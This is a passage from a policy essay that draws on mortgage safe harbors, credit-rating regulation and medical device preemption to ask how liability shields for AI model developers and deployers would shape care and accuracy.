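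The change weakened the legal role of the two companies' software, since a loan can now qualify whether or not they would buy it. But lenders set their rates partly with credit scores and other models, so a model's errors can now affect how well the law protects the lender. If a score wrongly rates a risky borrower as safe, the lender offers a low rate, which gives the lender the conclusive safe harbor and leaves a borrower who cannot repay with no claim. If the score had reflected the risk, the rate might have been high enough to leave the borrower a remedy. The price test also misses errors that all lenders share, because if they all underprice the same risk, their rates stay near the benchmark and the loans qualify.

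In December 2020 the CFPB also created a category of qualified mortgage based on how the loan performs. A fixed-rate first mortgage can qualify for the safe harbor after 36 months if the borrower has paid largely on time and the lender has generally kept the loan. Loans approved using a bad model are less likely to qualify, and the lender bears the early losses on them.

### The dispute over a score of 620

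Older evidence on whether lenders check less when someone else will bear the loss involves the FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, which runs from 300 to 850. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research in the 1990s that linked about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. Lenders came to treat 620 as a dividing line. The dispute over how carefully they checked borrowers is about selling loans rather than legal immunity, but the incentives are similar, since a lender that sells a loan usually passes on much of the default risk.

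*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors as securities. Keys and colleagues argued that lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's credit score was just above 620. Loans just above that cutoff defaulted about 10 to 25% more often than loans just below it, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues inferred that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans.

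Their method, regression discontinuity, relies on people near a cutoff being almost alike. A borrower who scores 621 should be about as likely to repay as one who scores 619. Default should fall gradually as scores rise, so the researchers fit one trend to the loans below 620 and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the trends at 620. A gap suggests that something besides the borrowers' risk changes there, but the method does not identify what. If investors' willingness to buy loans and lenders' screening rules both change at 620, the gap reflects both.

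Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, attribute the gap to lenders' own rules. An extra check costs about the same for every applicant but is more useful for risky ones, so it makes sense for lenders to check only applicants below some score. For example, if the check costs $200, catches a quarter of the applicants who would default, and saves $10,000 each time, it is worthwhile only if more than 8% of applicants would default.

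If the risk at a score of 620 is about 8%, the lender will check applicants just below that score but not those just above it. Among 100 applicants just below 620, the check removes two of the eight who would default, so six of the remaining 98 default, or 6.1%. The default rate just above 620 is still 8%, almost a third higher, even if the lender keeps every loan.

As evidence, Bubb and Kaufman looked at loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at a credit score of 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. They argue that the two companies had put the cutoff into their underwriting guidelines to show when a loan needed closer review, and that it spread through their software, contracts and monitoring.

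According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues objected that this test mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and argued that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig 2012) later located the effect in low-documentation subprime loans, where lenders' decisions changed in ways that did not show up in the information they reported to investors. This makes the explanation more plausible, because a lender has most reason to be careless about things the buyer cannot see.

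Both sides accept that lenders screened less carefully above 620, which shows that a widely used score can determine where many lenders start to check less carefully. Less checking can be the right choice, as it is in the example for a lender that bears its own losses. But if a sale or a legal shield relieved the lender of half the loss, the check would save the lender money only when more than 16% of applicants would default, and the lender would skip it for many risky borrowers. Keys and colleagues make a reasonable case that selling loans reduced screening in this way for poorly documented subprime loans. Their case is much weaker for mortgages in general, and the dispute does not provide an estimate of how much a legal shield would reduce lenders' care.

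### Competition between credit scores

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also required lenders to use FICO scores for the loans they bought. A lender that wanted to sell its loans, or protect them through the temporary category, generally had to buy the score. A competitor with a better score for mortgages faced much the same problem as the developer of model A, because lenders had a strong reason to buy the standard score instead.

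In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees both companies, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead. The three main American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, jointly own the score's developer. Like the less discriminatory score in the housing example, VantageScore 4.0 can count rent payments when a bureau has a record of them.

It is unclear how far practice had changed by late 2026. Lenders need more than permission to switch to VantageScore, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must adapt their software and prices to it, and investors need to know how much default risk a given score implies. Meanwhile, Fannie Mae reduced the role of any single credit score in November 2025 by dropping its minimum of 620 for loans that its Desktop Underwriter software assesses, which leaves more of the decision to the software.

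Even if many lenders switch, some errors will remain common to all of them, because both scores rely on the credit bureaus' files.

Competition could also reward lenient scores. Suppose two equally accurate scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always submits the higher score will raise its borrowers' average by about 11 points without making any loan safer. The effect would be smaller if the scores shared many errors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could prevent this selection by requiring both scores or by making each lender commit to one in advance.

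## Credit ratings written into financial regulation

Before 2008, lenders sold many of their mortgages to Wall Street banks, which bundled them into securities. Most investors who bought these securities relied on a credit rating, a letter grade for how likely a borrower or security is to repay in full. Three companies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, issued nearly all ratings. For decades, American regulators had accepted a high rating from these companies as evidence of safety, so when the ratings of mortgage securities proved wrong, the errors affected banks, insurers and funds at the same time.

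### How ratings entered the rules

In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade, the line between safer and more speculative bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in 1975 and accepted only those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch (Carrier Management, 2013). Its rule let brokers hold less capital (their own money, which absorbs losses) against highly rated bonds. The SEC called these agencies "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It later restricted money market funds mainly to highly rated short-term debt.

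By the 2000s, a rating could change how much capital a bank needed for much the same loans. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, American banks needed capital equal to 4% of the value of their mortgages, but only 1.6% for mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank with $100 million of mortgages could therefore free $2.4 million of capital by exchanging them for highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, extended the use of ratings in capital rules to many other countries. Its standard method also required $1.6 million of capital for $100 million of top-rated mortgage securities, but $28 million if their rating fell to BB.

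These rules let a bank rely on ratings to satisfy its regulator, but they did not protect it from damages. People it had harmed could still sue, and it bore its own losses if top-rated securities failed. But the bank did not have to judge the risk itself, and the rules did not reward it for doing so. Suppose two triple-A securities pay 5% and 5.5%, and the bank's analyst discovers that the second pays more because its loans are worse. The bank needs the same capital for either, so choosing the safer one lowers its income in any normal year. If she finds an unrated security that is safer than both, the bank needs more capital to hold it.

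The incentive resembles the lender's in the earlier example, where a liability shield covered the use of model S. It should be weaker than under full immunity because the investor still has money at stake. But a bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and depositors with government insurance have little reason to check what the bank owns.

### From a license to a shared error

Few agencies held the license that allowed their ratings to count for regulatory purposes. The SEC licensed more after 1975, but mergers absorbed them, and only the original three remained at the start of 2003. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues that this "regulatory license" also crowded out independent analysts, because investors had little reason to buy research when they could get a rating for free. An outside analyst was in much the same position as the developer of model A, who had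 a better product but could not give buyers the legal benefit.

Ratings were free to investors because the issuers of the securities paid for them. An issuer could ask several agencies how they would rate a deal and then hire a lenient one, a practice known as ratings shopping. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products, according to a 2010 statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By early 2007 such products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to press reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024).

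Many investors needed a rating agency's grade more than its analysis, so they may have had less reason to stop trusting an agency that inflated its grades. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that because these securities were highly rated, even $40 billion of them on the bank's books would not have seemed worth a closer look.

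The ratings depended on an assumption about how correlated mortgage defaults are. Banks divide a mortgage security into tranches, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a bank pools ten mortgages of $100,000, each with a 10% chance of default, and each default causes a $50,000 loss. A junior tranche takes the first $150,000 of losses, a middle tranche takes the next $50,000, and a senior tranche of $800,000 takes the rest. The senior tranche loses money only if at least five borrowers default.

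If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 0.16% chance of loss. An agency that gives its top rating to anything with less than a 0.2% chance of loss would give that rating to the senior tranche.

Now suppose defaults depend on national house prices. Prices have a 90% chance of holding up, in which case each borrower has a 5% chance of default. They have a 10% chance of falling, in which case each borrower has a 55% chance of default. The average chance of default is still 10%, so an agency that checked only the average would find nothing wrong. But the senior tranche now has a 7.4% chance of losing money, about 45 times the agency's estimate.

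Banks then pooled the tranches that were hard to sell into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pieces of other debts, and divided those into tranches too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that about 80% of these CDO tranches received triple-A ratings, although the CDOs consisted mostly of lower-rated pieces.

Suppose a bank buys the middle tranches from ten pools like the one above, each in a different city, for a total of $500,000. It makes them into a CDO with a top tranche of $400,000, which loses money only if at least three of the ten middle tranches fail. If all defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.02%, so the CDO's top tranche looks even safer than the senior mortgage tranche. But if house prices fall across the country, about nine of the ten middle tranches fail.

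| | If defaults are independent | If defaults depend on national house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average defaults among ten loans | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the senior mortgage tranche loses money | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| Chance that the CDO's top tranche loses money | 0.02% | 10% |

When prices fall, the senior mortgage tranche loses about 10% of its value on average, while the CDO's top tranche loses about 87%.

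A mistake in a rating model affects every deal the agency rates with it. According to the commission, Moody's model for subprime mortgages gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The agencies also based their CDO ratings on the existing ratings of the mortgage securities inside, so any error in those ratings carried over to the CDOs. An investor who bought 20 different triple-A securities to spread its risk may have been relying on the same assumption in all of them.

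### What happened to the top-rated securities

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States held that rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Across all grades, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to the commission's staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

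Writing ratings into the rules made these downgrades more harmful. Under Basel II's standard method, a fall from triple-A to BB increased the capital needed for a security more than seventeenfold for every bank that held it. Banks that could not raise the capital had to sell, which lowered prices for others with similar holdings. Institutions could therefore get into trouble together well before the mortgages produced large losses.

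The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report. Later loss figures also complicate the majority's view. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarizes research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on residential mortgage securities that had no backing from a government agency, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Total losses on these securities through 2013 were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. Triple-A subprime securities did well compared with other parts of that market.

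The high rate of downgrades is compatible with the modest losses. In the example, the senior mortgage tranche deserved a downgrade because its risk was 45 times what the agency thought, yet it kept about 90% of its value even when prices fell. Ospina and Uhlig's figures cover mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from them, where a wrong correlation assumption does the most damage. The figures are good evidence that triple-A mortgage securities were not generally worthless, but little evidence that the CDO ratings were sound.

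These figures don't show how much of the error came from regulation, since an agency can misjudge a new product even when regulators don't rely on its ratings. The best evidence on regulation's effect comes from ordinary corporate bonds. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2018) compares companies rated before the SEC's action in 1975 with companies given the same rating afterward. The later group was more likely to default or suffer other financial setbacks, which suggests that the agencies had lowered their standards. Companies that started at Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade if they were rated after the change. In an earlier version of the paper, Behr and colleagues found that the increase in defaults was larger among smaller companies, which are harder for outsiders to judge for themselves.

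This is reasonable evidence that the license lowered the quality of ratings, in a market with none of the complexity of CDOs. But the SEC's rule both kept competitors out and made ratings more necessary, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Other economic changes in the 1970s could also explain part of the difference. The study does not measure whether investors did less analysis of their own. The Mercatus Center points out that the agencies' record on corporate and government bonds also reassured buyers whom the rules did not cover.

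### Suing the agencies

The rules excused users of ratings from judging risk themselves, yet investors who lost money had difficulty recovering it from the agencies. Courts often treated ratings as opinions on matters of public concern, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects newspaper editorials. A 1982 SEC rule also exempted recognized agencies from a form of liability that accountants and other experts face when their work appears in an offering document.

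The protection was incomplete, since some courts refused to treat a rating as public speech when the agency had prepared it for a small group of investors. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* cites the federal government's 2013 lawsuit against S&P as a sign of continuing attention to the industry. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and a group of states, and Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in 2017.

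The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 repealed the SEC's exemption, which exposed rating agencies to new liability for ratings printed in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings there. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so the market for new issues briefly stalled. Within days the SEC announced that it would not enforce the requirement. Investors could still look up the ratings, and the agencies avoided most of the liability that Congress had tried to create.

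The Act also made it easier for investors to sue an agency for fraud. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the Act. The agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have become more concerned with protecting their reputations. Liability for developers may therefore not produce better models by itself, since a developer can also protect itself by making its model more pessimistic. However, corporate ratings were not the main problem in the crisis, and the study does not show how liability would affect ratings of mortgage securities.

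### Whether removing ratings restored diligence

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. National banks, for example, must now determine for themselves that a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. They may still consult ratings, but a rating alone is not enough. For mortgage securities, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula that accounts for overdue loans and how much loss the lower tranches can absorb.

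Section 939A does not apply to state insurance regulators, who still use ratings for most bonds but had already replaced them for mortgage securities. In 2009 their national association hired the investment manager PIMCO to model the losses on every insurer-held residential mortgage security without government-linked backing. A year later it hired BlackRock for commercial mortgage securities.

The new rules based the capital requirement on how the contractor's expected loss compared with the value at which the insurer carried the security in its accounts. If the model predicts that a security with a face value of $100 will lose $30, a life insurer that carries it at $70 has already allowed for the expected loss. The rules therefore treat the security as one of the safest and require capital of 0.4%, or about 28 cents. Under the old rules, a CCC rating would have required 23%, or about $16.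 If the loss turns out to be $50, the insurer loses another $20 and has set aside almost nothing to absorb it.

*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) finds that the reform eliminated capital buffers against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then became much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage security than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of money. The researchers used discontinuities in the reform to link this behavior to the capital rules. A 2020 version of the paper estimated the capital relief at more than $18 billion at the time of the reform. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of insurers' high-yield assets, the riskier part of their bond holdings.

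The reform did have a benefit, since an insurer that can keep a downgraded security does not have to sell it at the bottom of a panic. The weakness also lay mainly in how the rules used the models, because even a perfect estimate of the average loss does not show how much larger the loss could be. But the reform gave insurers no more reason to judge the risk themselves, and it made the system more dependent on a single judgment. Three or more agencies could previously disagree about a security, while an error by one contractor would now affect every insurer that held the securities it modeled.

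Insurers' demand still seems to follow the capital rules. Regulators are considering modeled capital charges for collateralized loan obligations, which are pools of company loans divided into tranches. Structured Credit Investor's *Risk-based capital modernisation a catalyst for insurance CLO allocations* reports researchers' estimate that insurers bought 20 to 30% of the junior triple-B tranches issued in the first half of 2025. The researchers expect one version of the proposal to stifle that demand. Demand for senior tranches could grow, because their capital charges would fall. Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* reports that the proposals would also tighten control of private letter ratings, which the public cannot see.

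Market shares are a rougher test. If Section 939A had freed investors to choose whichever analyst they trusted, we might expect the three large agencies to have lost market share. According to the SEC (2025), they held 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, and they earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023. S&P alone had about half of the ratings.

The total somewhat overstates the three agencies' position, because they rate nearly all government bonds, which account for more than three-quarters of all ratings. Without government bonds, their share is about 79%, and for asset-backed securities it is 67%. In 2023, Kroll, a smaller agency, rated every new American security backed by a mixed pool of commercial mortgages, while Moody's and S&P each rated about half of them. Kroll was also the top rater of mortgage securities in 2025 (Bancroft, 2026, *Kroll Stays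 Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*).

Competition has therefore grown most in the kind of product that failed in 2007. This could give investors a wider range of opinions, but it also gives issuers, who still pay for most ratings, more agencies to shop among. Market shares cannot show whether investors now do their own analysis.

Removing a rule also doesn't undo the habits and contracts that formed around it. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs, according to the newsletter Open Banker. A manager who works for such a fund needs one of the three ratings whatever federal regulations require.

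### The defense of reliance

Small investors cannot easily do the agencies' work. A mortgage security may contain thousands of loans, too many for a town's pension fund with two employees to examine. If 500 funds each spent $50,000 analyzing the same security, they would spend $25 million on work that one agency might do for far less. Requiring every investor to analyze its own holdings would probably lead small investors to hire a consultant, and many would hire the same one.

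Regulators need some measure of risk, and the alternatives to credit ratings also failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some of the big companies that arranged or insured CDOs kept large amounts of the risk because they "had believed their own models". These companies had the staff, the data and a strong financial reason to measure the risk correctly. Independent analysts can therefore still make the same error, particularly when they all rely on data from the same years of rising house prices.

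This weakens the claim that investors would have avoided the crisis if regulators had never mentioned ratings, but it does less to justify treating top-rated CDOs the same as top-rated bonds with decades of history. A regulator could let small investors rely on ratings for simple bonds but require more capital for new and complex securities, whatever their grade. It could also ask large banks to report how their top-rated holdings would fare if house prices fell everywhere at once. In the example, such a report would have exposed the CDO's problem without anyone having to estimate a correlation.

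## Approved medical devices and who can be sued

Federal review of a medical device can protect the manufacturer from damages claims, but it does not protect the hospital or doctor that uses the device. HUD's proposal would have done the reverse by protecting the lender and leaving the applicant to pursue the vendor. The protection for devices is also harder to get than the protections in housing, mortgages and ratings, because the manufacturer must first persuade a government agency that the device is safe and effective. Most devices reach patients by an easier route, which generally leaves their manufacturers open to lawsuits.

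### Approval and clearance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes replacement heart valves. Congress created this system in 1976, largely in response to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and several deaths. Lawsuits compensated the victims poorly. According to *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, women filed more than 200,000 claims, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and most victims received about $750 to $2,000.

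A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its studies, design, production methods and proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The agency weighs benefits against risks, so it can approve a dangerous device for patients with no better option. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, and it must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

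The main alternative to approval is clearance, often called the 510(k) process after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for approval but only 20 hours on one for clearance. Those averages come from a 1987 congressional hearing. Clearance was still far more common in 2005, when the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32.

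A comparison with an earlier device is only as reassuring as the evidence for that device. Small losses of safety can also accumulate. If each version of a device fails 5% more often than the one before, and that difference is too small for a reviewer to notice, the tenth successor will fail 63% more often than the original.

### The pacemaker and the catheter

The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It does not mention damages, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a state's ordinary negligence law counts as a requirement. The Court also had to decide whether the FDA had imposed any specific requirement that negligence law could conflict with.

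Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. The cause was apparently a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 with a letter warning Medtronic not to describe the clearance as official approval.

The Court let her claims proceed. It reasoned that the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form and had only allowed Medtronic to sell it as the equivalent of older products. The federal rules on manufacturing and labeling applied to almost all devices, so they were too general to displace state law. The Court added that a state may award damages for breaking duties that "parallel" federal requirements.

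Charles Riegel's case involved a balloon catheter that the FDA had approved in 1994. Two years later, his doctor used it to open a diffusely diseased and heavily calcified coronary artery, although the label advised against that use. The doctor also inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

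In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. Approval imposed specific federal requirements, because the manufacturer had to make the catheter almost exactly as its application described. A jury finding under New York law that the catheter should have been different would have added a state requirement to the federal ones, so the 1976 law preempted the claims.

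This ruling still allows parallel claims, in which a patient sues because the manufacturer broke a federal requirement. Suppose an approved design calls for a weld two millimeters wide. A patient can sue if the factory made hers one millimeter wide. If her weld met the specification but broke because two millimeters was too narrow, her claim fails. She may have trouble finding out which happened, since the detailed specifications are usually confidential.

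*Riegel* still governs these cases. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* describes a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in New York rejected the standard product liability theories, including defective design and manufacture, for an approved cochlear implant that short-circuited in an infant. *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies, seems to have made little difference. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense* (2025) reports that the first court to consider the question found preemption unaffected.

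### What a jury can add

Justice Scalia's majority opinion in *Riegel* argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device hurt but not the patients it helped. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, one catheter saves 20 lives and causes five deaths, while a gentler one saves 12 and causes one. The first saves four more lives on net, but a jury that hears about one of its five victims may decide that the manufacturer should have sold the second.

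In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had written that even thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems, and that lawsuits provide a separate layer of protection. She also pointed out that new drugs undergo a review at least as rigorous, yet courts had allowed lawsuits over approved drugs for decades. A manufacturer could still show the jury its FDA approval as evidence of care.

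Scalia's argument is strongest when the FDA knew about a danger and accepted it for the sake of a larger benefit, while Ginsburg's is strongest when the danger emerges later. If a defect kills one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that it will kill no one in a 500-patient trial. Among 250,000 patients, it would kill about 250. Ginsburg noted that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect appears only after approval.

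The justices also disagreed about why Congress had written the clause. Scalia suggested that Congress may have worried about patients who would go without new devices if juries in 50 states could judge every innovation. Justice Stevens voted with the majority because of the statute's wording, but he found no sign that Congress had considered this. He wrote that Congress had mainly wanted to stop states from running their own approval systems, but had chosen words that covered more than that. Lawmakers drafting a safe harbor for AI could also cover more than they intend if they displace state "requirements" without saying whether the term includes damages.

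### The Sprint Fidelis leads

In June 2004, the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that connect the heart to an implanted defibrillator, which detects dangerous heart rhythms and corrects them with a shock. Medtronic had filed a supplement to its approval for an older lead system instead of a new application. The FDA judges supplements under largely the same criteria as new applications.

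Two years later, patients began to receive painful, unnecessary shocks. Doctors in Minneapolis traced the shocks to fractures in the leads. Patients later alleged that Medtronic had defended the leads although it knew they were unsafe, and had delayed reporting failures to the FDA. They also alleged that after the FDA approved a corrected design in July 2007, Medtronic kept shipping the old one. The company recalled the leads that October, when about 257,000 remained in patients. MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009) linked at least five deaths to the fractures.

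In *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2009), a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed all 21 types of claim the patients brought, including negligence, failure to warn and fraud. The judge acknowledged that preemption leaves some injured people without a remedy. Faegre Drinker's *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011) reports that the ruling extinguished more than 8,000 claims. Congress seemed ready at the end of 2009 to reverse *Riegel* by statute, but it never did.

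Even with the shield, the failure cost Medtronic money. While the patients' appeals were pending, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would pay $268 million to settle the American lawsuits, without admitting liability. A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal the next day. If the settlement covered about 8,000 people, it came to roughly $33,500 each before lawyers' fees. Spread over all 257,000 leads, it was only about $1,040 each. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* cites an estimate that the recall would also cost Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, $287 million over five years.

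*Medical Device Regulation* (Dhruva and Redberg, 2012) uses the leads as an example of weak review before sale and weak monitoring afterward. The case mainly shows who bears the loss when an approved device turns out to be defective. It doesn't show that *Riegel* made Medtronic careless, since the company designed, sold and recalled the leads before the Court ruled.

### The deployer as the remaining defendant

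Preemption does not protect hospitals and doctors, because a malpractice suit concerns how they treated the patient rather than how the manufacturer made the device. Riegel could have argued that his doctor was careless to ignore the label. Most Sprint Fidelis patients had no such argument, because a surgeon who implanted a lead in 2005 could hardly have known that it would fracture. As a result, many patients had nobody they could sue successfully.

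When a hospital and a manufacturer are both at fault, the result depends on how the state divides damages. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient ten times the right dose, partly because its display is confusing and partly because a nurse misses the error. The harm is $1,000,000, and a jury would assign 70% of the blame to the manufacturer and 30% to the hospital. If the FDA had cleared the pump rather than approved it, the patient could recover the full amount, with $300,000 coming from the hospital and the rest from the manufacturer.

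If the FDA had approved the pump, her claim over the display would fail. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would get $300,000 from the hospital and bear the other $700,000 herself. In a state where any defendant at fault can owe the whole amount, the hospital might pay $1,000,000, with little chance of recovering any of it from the manufacturer. The hospital would have more than three times as much reason to catch such errors. It would also have a reason to buy a pump the FDA had only cleared, so that the manufacturer would share the bill. The manufacturer would have no legal reason to fix the display under either rule.

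This resembles what happened with small planes, whose pilots flew more carefully after Congress shielded the manufacturers. A hospital can double-check a dose but cannot test the welds inside a sealed lead. Shielding the developer therefore probably improves safety only when the deployer can detect the problem and would have to pay for missing it.

### Evidence from before and after *Riegel*

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) compares FDA approvals before and after the decision. Approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers took the new protection into account. Physicians' use of devices also changed in ways consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to physicians. An increase in high-risk approvals is not necessarily bad, since the riskiest devices often treat the sickest patients,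 but the finding does not show whether patients benefited from the protection.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel*, lawsuits over approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk cleared devices, so the shield did block claims. When a company faced a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to submit a new product of that type to the FDA. This effect lasted as long as the litigation, about seven years on average. Neither the companies' work in other product areas nor their patenting slowed down.

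These results support part of Scalia's argument, because patients may wait years for improved devices while a lawsuit continues. Manufacturers may delay a redesign partly because they fear a plaintiff will use it as evidence against the original. But Galasso and Luo also found that devices introduced during or after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by the types of injury reported. If lawsuits push manufacturers toward safer designs, a shield from liability removes some of that pressure.

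Earlier research by Galasso and Luo suggests that the effect of liability law on innovation depends heavily on which party the law protects. In one study, medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors became less willing to pay for technology that prevents mistakes. A law that shielded the users of AI models would likely have a similar effect. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that a surge in liability risk for companies supplying plastics for implants greatly reduced innovation in implants. Large suppliers had little to gain from this small market, so many withdrew.

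*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the closest evidence on what happens when manufacturers lose a liability shield. In the 1990s, many courts also treated FDA clearance as protection. When the FDA moved some types of device from Class II to Class I, it ended their review, and the manufacturers lost this defense. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that the FDA had not moved and found that serious adverse events declined. In slides from an earlier version, Rogers put the decline at 25%.

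Devices became safer after the safety review ended, and Rogers attributes part of the improvement to liability. Two further results support this explanation. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. And when the FDA later deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, safety did not detectably change. The devices were mature, low-risk products, so their manufacturers already understood how they failed. The result is weaker evidence about new implants or new AI systems, whose failures nobody has yet catalogued.

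None of these studies directly measures whether approved devices became more dangerous after *Riegel*, and the available data would make that hard to measure. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* warns that recalls depend on incomplete injury reports, and that some harmful products leave the market without a formal recall. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers file summary reports that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo counted 5.8 million of these, compared with 8.2 million public ones, and found that only public reports made lawsuits more likely. Patients may therefore fail to sue over a defect because they do not know about it, even when the law would allow the claim.

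### A certifier that missed a fraud

In Europe, a private company called a notified body certifies most higher-risk devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. PIP went bankrupt that year, and a French court later sent its founder to prison.

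TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design file and quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP employees hid the industrial gel before inspections. TÜV Rheinland did not test any implants or inspect PIP's business records.

Purchase records might have revealed the fraud at little cost. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so an inspector who finds invoices for only five tonnes of the approved gel knows something is wrong.

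Women then sued TÜV Rheinland, with mixed results. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to do whatever was necessary once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court held that national law determined when a certifier that broke these duties had to pay patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in a 2020 case brought by a health insurer it accepted that patients could in principle recover from a careless notified body. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 but cleared it on appeal in 2015. France's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found the company negligent.

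A certifier has little incentive to test carefully while its liability is in doubt. Suppose testing a few implants from a manufacturer's shelves costs €5,000 a year and would catch a fraud that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would do €50 million of harm. The test prevents €50,000 of expected harm, ten times its cost. But a certifier that will not have to pay for the harm saves nothing by testing, and it may lose the customer to a less demanding competitor. The EU's newer device regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to carry out surprise inspections at least once every five years.

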